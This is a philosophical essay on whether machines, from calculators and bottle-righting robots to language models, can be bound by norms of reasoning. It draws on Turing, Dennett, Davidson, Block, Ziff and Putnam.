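# Can machines be bound by norms of reasoning?

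## The question and the ideas it needs

A norm of reasoning is a standard by which a step of thought is correct or incorrect. People can be right or wrong by such standards, try to meet them, and are held responsible when they fail. Philosophers have debated since the first electronic computers whether a machine can be bound by these norms in the same way, or can only produce output that fits them. The question applies to robots and pocket calculators as well as language models, the programs behind chatbots.

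A pupil adds 34957 and 70764 and writes 105621, and a faulty calculator gives the same answer. The right answer is 105721. The tens column comes to 12, and both failed to carry the 1 into the hundreds column. A teacher corrects the pupil. She points at the column, perhaps asks how the 6 came about, and expects the pupil to see the slip and take more care with the next sum. Nobody does this with the calculator; a technician replaces a part, or the owner throws it away.

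The natural reason for treating the pupil and the calculator differently is that the pupil was trying to get the sum right, by a rule she understands, and owes some account of the result. A machine might meet one of these conditions without the rest. The answer itself can't justify the difference, because both gave the same one. Nor can the physical cause of the calculator's error, because a tired brain also drops a carry from physical causes. Correction works on pupils and not on calculators, which might seem to justify the difference, but a language model will often produce a corrected sum, with an apology, when a user points out the mistake, and it is far from obvious that this amounts to what the pupil does.

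### Norms and laws of nature

The simplest norm of reasoning is consistency, which forbids believing both a claim and its denial. Another is modus ponens, which Boghossian (2005), in *Rules, Meaning and Intention*, states as a rule for belief. Whoever believes p, and believes that if p then q, should believe q, other things being equal. Other things are not equal when, for example, someone believes that it is Monday and that the shop opens on Mondays, but finds the door locked. She should then give up one of her original beliefs rather than conclude that the shop is open. Logic determines what follows from her beliefs, but not which one to drop. The philosopher Gilbert Harman therefore denied that norms of reasoning can be derived directly from logic. Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, attributes part of the ensuing dispute to a failure to distinguish different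 kinds of normative assessment.

Addition is a stricter norm because it fixes one right answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has added. Which answer is correct depends on the rule. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), someone has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 under the rule "add 2". Continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with the rule, but 13, 19, 20 does not.

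A norm can be broken and still hold. If a planet left its predicted path, astronomers would look for an unseen body or revise the law, but they would not say the planet had made a mistake. When a pupil forgets to carry a digit, the pupil is wrong and the rule for addition is unchanged. People regularly break norms of reasoning, and *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) reviews some of the psychological evidence. In the best-known case, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people who read a description of Linda, a former student activist, judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

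The mathematician Alan Turing made a similar distinction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), between rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, and laws of behaviour, such as that a man squeaks if you pinch him. A person can be conscious of a rule of conduct and act on it, while a law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to the body. Turing used the distinction to answer the argument that humans cannot be machines because no list of rules covers everything they do. He replied that the lack of a complete list of rules of conduct is no evidence against complete laws of behaviour. The same creature can also be subject to both rules of conduct and laws of behaviour, so showing that a machine obeys the laws of physics in every detail does not show that it is bound by no norms.

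Some philosophers treat norms of reasoning as part of what makes something thought. Kant held that logic concerns how the understanding ought to proceed, not how it does. Frege held that the laws of logic prescribe how one should think "if one is to think at all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* explains this tradition by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Traffic rules regulate driving, which could go on without them. The rules of chess make chess possible, and someone who ignores them when moving the pieces is not playing chess at all. If the norms of logic are like the rules of chess, an episode that nobody could assess by them would not count as thought. We would then have to settle whether a machine can be bound by these norms before we could settle whether it thinks.

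Norms of reasoning call for rational competence, the ability to form and revise beliefs and choices as reasons require. Much AI research uses "rational" more narrowly, to describe an agent whose actions maximise expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* objects that this definition loses the connection with reasons. The objection seems fair, because a program could pick the best action from a stored table every time, and its success would not show whether it could give up a belief on learning that the evidence was bad.

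### Four relations to a norm

A system conforms to a rule when it behaves as the rule requires, whatever the cause. A pupil who copies the correct sum from her neighbour conforms to the rule for addition, and so does one who guesses it.

To follow a rule, rather than merely conform to it, a system must do what the rule requires because it grasps it as a rule. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson once described a dog that has learned to keep its muddy paws off the chairs. The dog has found that climbing on them isn't worthwhile, but has no idea of the real reason, which is that mud damages the fabric. The dog is a harder case than the lucky guesser because its behaviour is reliable and its owner trained it to fit the rule. Most machines are more like the dog than the guesser.

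According to Boghossian, rule-following is distinctive because it involves a commitment that the person has accepted. The thought that it is snowing is true or false whether or not the thinker has accepted any standard. A person who follows a rule can also be assessed by a standard she has accepted, even a bad one, such as the gambler's rule that a long run of red makes black more likely. Philosophers disagree about whether accepting a rule means forming an intention to conform to it.

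To strive after a norm is to try to meet it, which people show by checking their work, correcting it and changing their method when it fails. If the pupil adds the columns again from the bottom up, finds 105721, and from then on writes her carried 1s in small figures above the sum, she is striving. She may well have been striving when she got 105621 too, since a person can strive and still fail to conform. The copying pupil, by contrast, conforms without striving.

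Someone is answerable for a result when others may justifiably demand reasons for it, and may criticise her if she has none. Answerability does not depend on effort, so a pupil who never checked her answer owes the teacher the same explanation as one who did. People also make themselves answerable by their own acts. An accountant who signs off a total of 105,621 commits herself to that figure, and her clients can hold her to it.

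A competent pupil usually stands in all four relations at once, and people rarely need to distinguish them in everyday talk about "knowing how to add", but they do need to when talking about machines.

### How a calculator adds and how a language model writes

An automatic calculator is a machine that carries out fixed arithmetical or logical steps without a person intervening. Inside, it typically works in binary notation, where each column holds only a 0 or a 1 and the columns are worth one, two, four and so on. Three is 11 and one is 01. Each column has its own small circuit with three inputs: the two digits to be added and the carry from the column on its right. The circuit puts out a digit, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and a carry, which is 1 if at least two of them are. For 3 + 1 the columns, worked from right to left, look like this:

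| | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number (3) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second number (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry coming in | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit put out | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the ones column, both inputs are 1, so the digit is 0 and a 1 is carried to the twos column. There, the first number's 1 and the carried 1 again give 0 and a carry. The fours column has only the carry, so its digit is 1. The answer is 100, which is binary for four. In the hardware, a 1 is a high voltage, a 0 is a low voltage, and the carry is the voltage on a wire between two circuits.

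If someone cuts the wire between the ones and the twos, the twos column puts out 1, nothing reaches the fours, and the machine shows 010, so its answer to three plus one is two. This is a small version of the pupil's slip. The damaged circuit obeys the laws of electricity as well as the sound one did, but it no longer adds, which is what its makers and users wanted it to do.

People also supplied the pattern that the circuit copies. *Thinking Like a Machine*, by Saha, Brooker and colleagues, goes back to Turing's 1936 paper, which broke down the work of human clerks, then called "computers", into steps so small that they can be carried out without understanding. Saha, Brooker and colleagues stress that somebody still has to devise the instructions. Wittgenstein remarked that Turing's machines are humans who calculate, and Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*,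 connects this remark with Wittgenstein's reading of the 1936 paper. But clerk and machine differ even in Turing's own account of 1950. The clerk has no authority to deviate from the book of rules, which implies that he could, while the machine's control unit is built so that it executes its instructions in the right order.

A language model, by contrast, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers that are set by training, and no programmer writes it a rule for addition. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, which is a word or part of one. A training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these steps, developers usually train the model further on examples of good replies, on people's ratings of its answers, and on problems, many of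 them mathematical, whose solutions a computer can check. To produce text, the model computes the probabilities for the next piece, selects a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the answer, and for a long sum this may include the columns and carries.

Turing distinguished two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion occurs when the output is taken to mean something false. The calculator with the cut wire commits both. A language model that outputs 105621 normally commits only an error of conclusion, because every operation inside it worked as it should. In that respect it is closer to the pupil. But an error of conclusion requires that the output mean something, and it matters whether it means anything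 to the machine or only to the people who read it.

### The debate of 1950 and 1952

The wrong sum comes from Turing's 1950 paper. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. In one example, the interrogator asks for 34957 plus 70764 and after about thirty seconds gets 105621. Turing does not comment on the wrong answer, but he later says that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes deliberately, to avoid giving itself away. In that case, 105621 would be neither a fault nor an oversight. Turing also replies to Ada Lovelace's claim that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to perform.

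On 10 January 1952 the BBC recorded a discussion called "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?". It was broadcast on 14 and 23 January, according to the Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/6*, and IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* puts the audience at roughly 100,000. Several listeners complained that the speakers never defined thinking. Turing had declined to define it. He proposed instead that a jury should question a hidden machine about anything, and that the machine should pass if it fooled a considerable proportion of the jurors. He also denied that computers are infallible and said that devising checks on their accuracy was an important part of the art of using them, a remark that leaves the checking to the user.

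Max Newman, a mathematician, described a program for a chess problem with a forced mate in two. The machine tries a move at random, works through the consequences, and prints "wrong move" if there is no mate. When it finds the right move, it replaces its instruction to choose at random with an instruction to play that move. Newman thought one could fairly call this learning. The program tests a result and changes its method, which are marks of striving, but the programmer specified both the test and the change in advance.

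Jefferson, the sceptic, did not see how a machine could dislike a programme and refuse to have anything to do with it. Newman answered that he could write a routine to print "I don't like your programme", but that Jefferson would certainly think this a childish trick, and that it was hard to say exactly what he wanted instead. Jefferson replied that he wanted the machine to reject the problem because it offended the machine in some way. Richard Braithwaite, the philosopher who led the discussion, had a more definite idea of what machines lacked. He said it is easy to build a device that corrects itself against one feature of its surroundings, but people can learn from almost any feature because they attend to what interests them, and their interests come from appetites and desires. He thought a machine that could learn in this general way would probably need something corresponding to appetites.

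Newman noticed a limit in Turing's test. The jury may not examine and criticise the machine's method, and has to judge by whether it finds correct answers reasonably quickly. This suits a test of conformity better than a test of rule-following, because two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Turing had already given part of a reply in 1950, when he pointed out that the questioner can ask for the reasons. In his example of an oral examination, a sonnet's writer has to explain why "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day", and answers that it wouldn't scan. Teachers use the same method to find out whether a pupil has understood something or learned it by rote. It is less clear how much the method establishes about a machine trained on many such explanations.

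### Consciousness and moral responsibility

Whether a machine can be bound by norms of reasoning seems at first to be a different question from whether it is conscious. An experienced cashier can add up a bill while thinking about lunch, yet her total is still right or wrong and she is still responsible for explaining it. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious, but he did not think the mystery had to be solved before we could answer whether machines think. Jefferson had taken the opposite view in a 1949 lecture, saying that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. *Can Machines Think*, an early criticism of Turing, goes further and makes the connection part of what "machine" means. It argues that people use the word for something without consciousness, intelligence or will, so the claim that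 machines think is bound to baffle them. But this definition doesn't settle the question, because we can ask it about "built systems" instead. Jefferson's demand is a more serious objection to separating the two questions, because grasping a reason, or caring whether one is right, may involve feeling something.

Moral responsibility also seems separable from being bound by norms of reasoning. A seven-year-old who answers 105621 owes her teacher a reason for it, but she has done nothing wicked. Braithwaite said in 1952 that a machine can think without a sense of duty or anything like a will. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* argues that one common definition makes rationality and ethics inseparable. If "rational" means maximising utility, and people then use utility to judge conduct as good or correct, nobody can act rationally but unethically. The paper therefore rejects the definition.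 Its argument assumes that every standard for judging conduct is ethical, which is false because the rule for addition is a standard but not an ethical one.

A stronger reason for joining the two questions comes from a line of thought, going back to Kant, that judging something to be so already means taking responsibility for its being so. This is a responsibility to have reasons, and it need not be moral. But some philosophers think that only a being capable of moral responsibility can take on responsibility of any kind. On their view, a machine that cannot be blamed for anything cannot make a judgement even about a sum.

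## When a robot's behaviour makes it an agent

Philosophers usually explain agency by starting from deliberate human action. Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that this makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds. In their 2011 book on group agency, Christian List and Philip Pettit started instead with a small robot that sets fallen bottles upright. Nobody would ask this robot to explain itself, but it does more than an adding circuit. This makes it a good case for testing how far behaviour alone can go towards making a machine bound by norms of reasoning.

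### The bottle robot

*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) again describes the robot, which works on a flat surface such as a table top. Its receptors scan the glasses, cups and bottles there and register whether each is upright or on its side. If one is on its side, the robot rolls up to it, grips it and levers it upright, adjusting to the object's size, shape, distance and direction.

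An agent must have a purpose and keep pursuing it as circumstances vary. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but it has to cope with little more than changes in the sun's angle, and Pettit thinks it implausible to call it an agent. An agent has to cope with more variation than that, so it needs an inner state that changes with what is in front of it and then steers its behaviour. Pettit calls this state a representation and leaves open what form it takes. In the robot, it could be a few stored numbers for the position and tilt of a bottle.

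A system is a minimal agent if it reliably represents its surroundings and reliably acts on those representations to achieve its purposes. In Hume's terms, which Pettit borrows, it acts to fulfil its desires according to its beliefs. Pettit calls reliability in forming beliefs epistemic rationality and reliability in acting on them practical rationality. He requires both only in normal circumstances, which must be identified by independent criteria. Otherwise, one could call circumstances abnormal whenever a robot failed, and every robot would count as perfectly reliable.

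Whether a system is an agent depends as much on what it would do in other situations as on what it actually does. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but the group's organisation doesn't determine what it would have done if there had been a life raft. The robot's construction, by contrast, determines what it would do with a taller bottle, even if it never encounters one.

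The robot can fail epistemically. In bad light it may register an upright bottle as fallen, and with the lights off it may register nothing. It would probably also register a life-size photograph of a fallen bottle as a real one, then roll up and close its grip on nothing, which would be the right action given what it had registered. The robot can also fail practically, as when it correctly registers the position of a bottle near the edge of the table but still knocks it to the floor.

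These mistakes need not make the robot irrational in the ordinary sense, since a good photograph can fool a sensible person and careful people drop things. But if, in good light, the robot registered a bottle as upright and kept trying to lift it, or registered the same bottle as both upright and fallen, its states would be inconsistent. If those states really are beliefs and desires, we could criticise them by the norm of consistency we apply to people.

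### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that a robot's internal states are beliefs and desires if treating them that way works well enough. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. Most people rely on an alarm clock this way without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would need the physical stance to predict what it would do if pumped full of liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly.

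The bottle robot's purpose is to have the bottles upright. A fallen bottle is in plain view on its left, so it ought to believe that the bottle is there, and we predict that it will go left. We can predict this without knowing anything about its motors or program.

Dennett holds that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour can be predicted, reliably and in quantity, by attributing them to it. He excludes objects such as the lectern in his lecture room, even though the method seems to work on them, because we learn nothing new from it. We could predict that the lectern will stay put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, makes the same point about a hammer and argues that language models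 are different. A user who wants to guess how a chatbot will answer a complaint gets little help from knowing that it selects pieces of text by probability, and does much better by treating it as something that understands the complaint and wants to help.

Dennett argues that the intentional stance captures something real about behaviour, even if a better-informed observer could predict that behaviour without mentioning beliefs. An engineer can already do this for a thermostat, and Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could do it for people, particle by particle. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians could predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords, but they would not see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. The bottle robot shows a modest pattern of this kind, since many different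 paths and grips all end with an upright bottle. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but their choice does not affect whether it works.

When we take the intentional stance towards a system, we first assume that it is rational, meaning that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and nothing that contradicts them. We then lower our estimate of its rationality as its behaviour requires. A false belief needs a special explanation, and most of that explanation consists of true beliefs. For example, a man might wrongly believe there is a snake on the next barstool because he seems to see one, while being right about where he is sitting. If we have to lower the estimate too far, we can no longer use the stance to work out what the system believes. Dennett thinks that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact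 about exactly what they believe.

Suppose the robot rolled around at random, lifting some bottles and knocking others over. We could not accuse it of irrational beliefs about bottles, because we would have no grounds for saying it had any beliefs about them. A system has to be mostly rational before it can be irrational, just as only someone who is playing chess can make an illegal move.

Dennett admits that the beliefs of the simplest systems have little definite content. A thermostat has no concept of heat, and the same mechanism, attached to other parts, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As we give it a camera that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel, it fits fewer other uses, and its beliefs become more definitely about the temperature of a room. He sees no point between the thermostat and a person at which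 real belief begins. The bottle robot would rank a little above the thermostat on this scale.

### Davidson on charity and on Turing's test

In *Turing's Test* and a companion essay, *Representation and Interpretation*, Donald Davidson also made rationality a condition of having beliefs, but he demanded much more of the believer. His view rests on the principle of charity, which says that to understand what other people say and think, we have to assume that they are largely rational by our own standards. An astronomer does not have to assume this about black holes. If a woman clearly believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and we take one of her remarks to mean that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misunderstood her. Davidson's reason is that a belief's logical relations to other beliefs largely determine which belief it is. In his view, something that breaks too many of these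 relations is not thought at all.

It follows that nothing can have just one belief. Davidson imagines a computer that lists an Alitalia flight from Turin to London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. We can learn the departure time from the computer, but the computer does not know it, because it does not know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Wanting to win at chess likewise requires some idea of what winning is, and other desires that compete with this one. By this standard, the bottle robot has representations of bottles but no beliefs about them, since it has no idea that bottles hold liquid or that glass breaks.

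The dispute with Dennett is partly about where on a scale to start using the word "belief", because Davidson also thought that the capacity for thought comes in degrees, as it does in a growing child. Where we start affects how we may criticise the robot. If the robot has no beliefs and registers a bottle as both upright and fallen, it has a fault but has not contradicted itself.

A machine that could talk would have more chance to show what else it knew, but Davidson argued that words alone are not enough to show that it thinks. He simplified Turing's game so that an interrogator questions one hidden object and decides whether it thinks. The interrogator cannot see whether the object is a person, which would normally settle the question, and so has to find out what it means by its words. If it answers in good English and shows knowledge of the world, this cannot be an accident. Somebody's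 thought must be responsible, but it may be the programmer's. She could have connected the words with things herself and given the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The machine would then mean nothing by the sentences on the screen, even though they had a meaning.

A machine in Turing's test might print "The bottle has fallen over" in all the right conversations even if no bottle had ever affected what it printed. To find out whether it is talking about bottles, the interrogator has to tip one over in front of it and see whether its answers change. Davidson accepted judging a machine from the outside, but he thought Turing's test hid too much of what an observer could otherwise see. The machine's body matters because the machine has to respond to things that the interrogator can perceive too. Davidson also thought that communication would be limited if the machine's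 movements expressed emotion very differently from ours.

Davidson also argued that thought needs a history of the right sort, though he conceded that it is unclear what sort. Someone could build a machine that prints "That's a dog" whenever there is a dog in front of it, though it has never learned anything from dogs. Davidson compared it with a man who learned the word "dog" from cogs, imaginary animals that look exactly like dogs but are not. When this man calls a dog a "dog", he makes a mistake, because he uses the word to mean cogs. The example shows that the man's history settles what he means by his word, but it doesn't follow that a machine without such a history means nothing. A follower of Dennett would look at how well we can predict the machine's behaviour by supposing that it believes there is a dog.

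Davidson's idea of a programmer who supplies the connections between words fits the computers of his time better than language models, which get those connections from training text. Most of that text was written by people who had seen dogs and bottles, and many models also learn from photographs. It is hard to say whether this is the right sort of history by Davidson's criteria, though he seemed to allow that we can know someone we have only corresponded with.

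### Block's lookup table

Davidson still thought that a human interpreter could tell whether a machine thinks by observing it for long enough. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that no behaviour could guarantee that a machine thinks. He was arguing against the view that intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. The view is about a capacity rather than actual responses because people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid are still intelligent.

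Block designed a machine to refute the view that behaving intelligently is enough to be intelligent. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers lists all of those in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by deciding what one particular person would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine searches the stored list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. The machine responds sensibly to everything, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

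The same method would work for a robot. Block supposes that its eyes deliver pictures made of a fixed number of black or white dots. It could then receive only finitely many series of pictures in an hour, and the programmers could store a movement for each. A bottle robot built like this would set bottles upright as well as the ordinary one. It would arguably meet Pettit's conditions too, because its place in the table changes with the scene and determines what it does next. So a robot could be a minimal agent without doing anything we would be inclined to call working something out.

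The obvious reply is that the table is too big. Block himself supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Addition shows the problem on a smaller scale. A table with the sum of every pair of five-digit numbers needs 8.1 billion entries, while a binary adder needs only 17 small circuits, one for each binary digit. For ten-digit numbers, the adder needs 34 circuits and the table needs ten billion times as many entries as before.

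Block answers that his machine only has to be conceivable, because a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every conceivable case. This is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour, but a much weaker one to someone who treats behaviour as evidence of it. If no lookup table that fits into the universe could keep up an hour of free conversation, a machine that does so must produce its replies some other way. Dennett makes a related point about the brain. Because it is finite and compact yet copes with an almost unlimited range of situations, he infers that it must have some efficient way of representing them. Behaviour therefore limits what the inner process could be, even if it does not define thought.

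How tight the limits are depends on the test. Block notes that a programmer could cut the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English, or have the machine imitate a person who rambles and doesn't listen. The programmer could also borrow tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and printing a stock question about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Passing a short or friendly test therefore shows little about a machine.

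Another reply adds a condition on the inner process, for instance that the system must not depend on a search that grows explosively with the length of the conversation. Block thinks this concedes his point that the inner process matters. He also doubts that the condition is the right one. A cleverly compressed table might meet it if a system only has to delay the explosive growth for long enough, and people might fail it if a system has to avoid that growth altogether.

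He does not have a full account of the right process. He says it needs a certain "richness", which may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. It need not resemble what happens in people, so Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent. If a machine's makers build in general methods of learning, the intelligence it shows belongs to the machine and not to them, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to its parents.

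Human minds are finite, but people understand sentences they have never met before. Davidson inferred, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, that they must work out the meaning of a sentence from its parts. Block's lookup table never puts a sentence together from parts, but language models do, so they are not tables of that kind, although they can also reproduce passages from their training text. A tester who suspects rote answers can ask for something nobody could have stored, such as the sum of two random twenty-digit numbers.

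### Whether the robot can ask what it ought to believe

The ordinary bottle robot isn't a lookup table either, because it applies one general procedure to bottles of any size in any position. Unless we agree with Davidson that having a belief requires having many others, we can treat the robot as having a few beliefs and desires and assess it as rational or irrational. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä say that probably most roboticists and many philosophers would accept that robots can have beliefs, desires and intentions about the world. Whether robots can have beliefs about their own beliefs, set their own goals or recognise reasons is much more controversial. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine, for example, a robot that wants to do more maths but wonders whether it should rescue a child instead.

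But so far we have done all the assessing. When we use Dennett's method, we work out what the robot ought to believe, and when we interpret someone as Davidson describes, we use our own norms. The bottle robot can meet these standards without any idea that they exist. If it registers a fallen bottle in dim light, it rolls up and grips. A person in the same light may wonder whether she is looking at a bottle or a shadow, and whether she should make up her mind before turning on the lamp.

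An engineer could give the robot a routine that turns on the lamp and scans again whenever the light is low. This would make it more reliable, and so more rational in Pettit's sense, but all its states would still be about bottles and light. If the robot also stored a number for how trustworthy each scan is, it would be a step closer, because it would have a state about its own representations. But it could use this number as a thermostat uses the temperature, rescanning whenever the number fell below, say, 0.8. It could not ask whether 0.8 was the right threshold, or whether it ought to believe what the scan showed.

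As Hakli and Mäkelä note, roboticists tend to answer that they can engineer any missing capacity into the next generation of robots. In one respect they have, since a language model can write "Should I believe this?" in the middle of its working and go back over a step. But the words alone do not show that the machine has asked itself anything, because Block's programmers could have put the same words into their table. In his account of groups, Pettit requires more than minimal agency. A group must also be able to make and honour commitments, and a person who avows a belief makes a commitment of this kind.

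## Whether expressive behaviour can show rational competence

A teacher who watches a pupil add can see more than the total. The pupil may hesitate over the tens column, say "no, hang on" and rub out the 6. Philosophers call the faces, gestures, tones and words that show a state of mind expressive behaviour, and it is partly how we tell whether someone has rational competence. Since engineers can build robots that frown and hesitate, one might argue as follows:

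1. We recognise reasoners partly by their expressions of doubt, surprise, correction and regret.
2. Like expressions warrant like attributions.
3. A robot could show these expressions.
4. So we could recognise a robot as a reasoner.

In the conclusion, "recognise" has to mean more than "take for". Patients may take a con man in a white coat for a doctor, but they don't recognise him as one, because he isn't one. The argument has to give us good grounds for thinking the robot is a reasoner, not just explain why we would think so.

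We recognise reasoners partly by their expressions, but their words and corrections tell us more about their reasoning than their frowns do. An examiner who never sees a candidate's face can tell from a crossed-out digit with another above it that the candidate noticed a slip. A poker player can have doubts without showing them, and a woman with a paralysed face can still keep accounts.

Whether similar expressions justify similar attributions of rational competence depends on what makes two expressions similar. If two frowns are similar whenever the brows move in the same way, a robot can easily frown as we do, but its frown may not justify any conclusion about its reasoning. If the frowns must also have similar causes and consequences, a robot's frown would be much better evidence about its reasoning, but it is harder to show that a robot could frown in this sense. The argument looks stronger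 than it is if we use the loose sense when asking what robots can do and the strict sense when asking what we can conclude from their expressions.

### Ziff's objection that robots are not alive

In "The Feelings of Robots" (1959), Paul Ziff denied that any display could show that a robot had feelings. He argued that only living things can literally have feelings, and that a robot is an assembly of manufactured parts that can break down but cannot die. Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, defends Ziff and explains that his point was about language. For Ziff, "the robot feels tired", taken literally, is a contradiction because "feels tired" applies only to living things. Better engineering would therefore make no difference, and Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, likewise finds that the argument does not depend on any particular technology.

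Ziff also argued that a robot's displays are evidence about its maker, since what it does depends on the maker's whim. An engineer could program a robot to act tired after lifting a feather, or to cry out when gently stroked. If the robot groaned only after lifting a piano, the engineer would merely have chosen a more fitting cue. Long compares such a robot to an actor who displays sorrow and anguish without feeling them. But we understand what it is for an actor to pretend because we know what he is like when he is sincere. If a robot only ever performed, it would be unclear what its performance was a pretence of.

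Ziff thought the same held for reasoning. He wrote that "Robots may calculate but they will not literally reason," and that they may voice apologies without actually apologising. If he was right, a robot that announces a wrong total and then says "Sorry, my mistake" has not admitted an error.

J. J. C. Smart, who identified sensations with brain processes, opposed Ziff three months later in the same journal, in *Professor Ziff on robots*. The philosopher William Lycan later devised a case that shows how much of Ziff's position depends on life alone. Lycan imagines that scientists synthesise billions of human cells and assemble them into Hubert, a molecular duplicate of an existing person. Hubert is artificial, but hardly anyone would deny that he had experiences. Long agrees, because Hubert is a living organism. But then having a maker, even one who planned everything in detail, can't be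 what disqualifies the robot from having experiences.

Long argues that life matters because living things have needs. He cites Wittgenstein's remark that we cannot imagine a stone in pain, but that pain seems able to "get a foothold" when we look at a wriggling fly. Long says a toy beetle with a watch battery might wriggle just as well, but its movements would no longer suggest pain once we knew what it was. We see the fly as trying to get free because we know that flies avoid capture and search for food. A robot may recharge itself regularly and become aggressive when someone gets in its way, but Long thinks its smooth running still matters to us and not to the robot.

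### Putnam on decision and discovery

Hilary Putnam's *Robots* (1964) replies to another version of the argument, which Putnam had heard from Ziff in conversation. Ziff argued that if something in the garden looks and grows like a flower but turns out to contain gears and tiny furnaces, we call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. He concluded that structure settles whether a thing is alive, and that only living things are conscious. Putnam answered that we naturally judge plants by their structure because they don't do much, but that when something acts like a person, the way its behaviour is organised should count for more. He also imagined two robots with the same psychology, one soft and the other made of hardware, and did not believe that the meaning of "alive" forces us to say that only the soft one is conscious.

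The robot in Putnam's main example, Oscar, obeys the same psychological laws as people, which is a stronger condition than behaving like them. His internal states must relate to one another, to what he senses and to what he does in the same way that human beliefs, wishes and sensations do, whatever he is made of. Oscar can also learn, which was Putnam's answer to the objection that a robot only plays back behaviour as a gramophone record plays back music. If a robot invents a joke after growing up among people, the joke is not its programmer's.

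Robots of this kind would correct themselves. One might call something red, learn from further evidence that it is not, and say "well, it looked red". It might answer "I think so" when asked whether the red was the same shade all over. These are the expressions of doubt and correction that the argument needs, and they depend on the evidence, unlike the groan of Ziff's robot. But Putnam did not conclude that Oscar is conscious. He thought all the usual arguments for and against robot consciousness failed.

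To explain why, Putnam imagined that the robots build robots of their own, which he wrote in capitals as ROBOTS. A robot philosopher knows everything about the physical construction and psychology of a ROBOT, and asks whether it is really conscious. Putnam thought this philosopher would have nothing left to find out, and would have to decide whether to treat ROBOTS as members of his linguistic community or as machines. According to Putnam, we are in the same position towards Oscar. Until we decide, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. If we do decide, Putnam would prefer to include Oscar, because discriminating between hard and soft bodies seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. A commentator at the symposium for which he wrote the paper found him "too ready to give robots the vote".

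The story of the ROBOTS will not persuade someone who thinks there is a further fact about whether Oscar is conscious. They will say that there is such a fact about the ROBOTS too, and that the robot philosopher cannot discover it. Putnam replies that nobody has given any reason to believe in such a fact. His reply makes the belief look unfounded but does not refute it.

There is much more to discover about rational competence. We can find out whether the robot Oscar withdraws a claim when the evidence turns against it, and whether the same internal states explain his mistake and his correction. A frown that appears at random is not a sign of doubt, whatever we decide. Putnam's conclusion also depends on such discoveries, because the decision he describes arises only once we know that the robot's psychology matches ours. Decision matters more when we ask whether to hold a robot to what it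 says, because holding someone to their word is something people do.

### What carries over from feelings to reasoning

Most of Ziff's examples are feelings such as tiredness, and a robot that groaned without feeling anything would not be tired. Doubt about a sum, however, need not feel like anything in particular. A woman who doubts her total adds it up again, asks a colleague or refuses to sign. If the total mattered and nothing stopped her, but she did none of these things, we would wonder whether she doubted it. Surprise requires an expectation that has turned out wrong. Regret usually hurts, but it also involves the judgement that one made a mistake and a readiness to act differently, and a machine without feelings might have both. A correction made for the right reason is itself a piece of reasoning, whereas a groan is a sign of some other state.

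The comparison with an actor therefore works less well for reasoning than for emotion. An actor can weep on stage without being sad, but if the audience keeps handing him new columns of figures, he cannot keep announcing correct totals unless he adds them up or gets help from someone or something that does.

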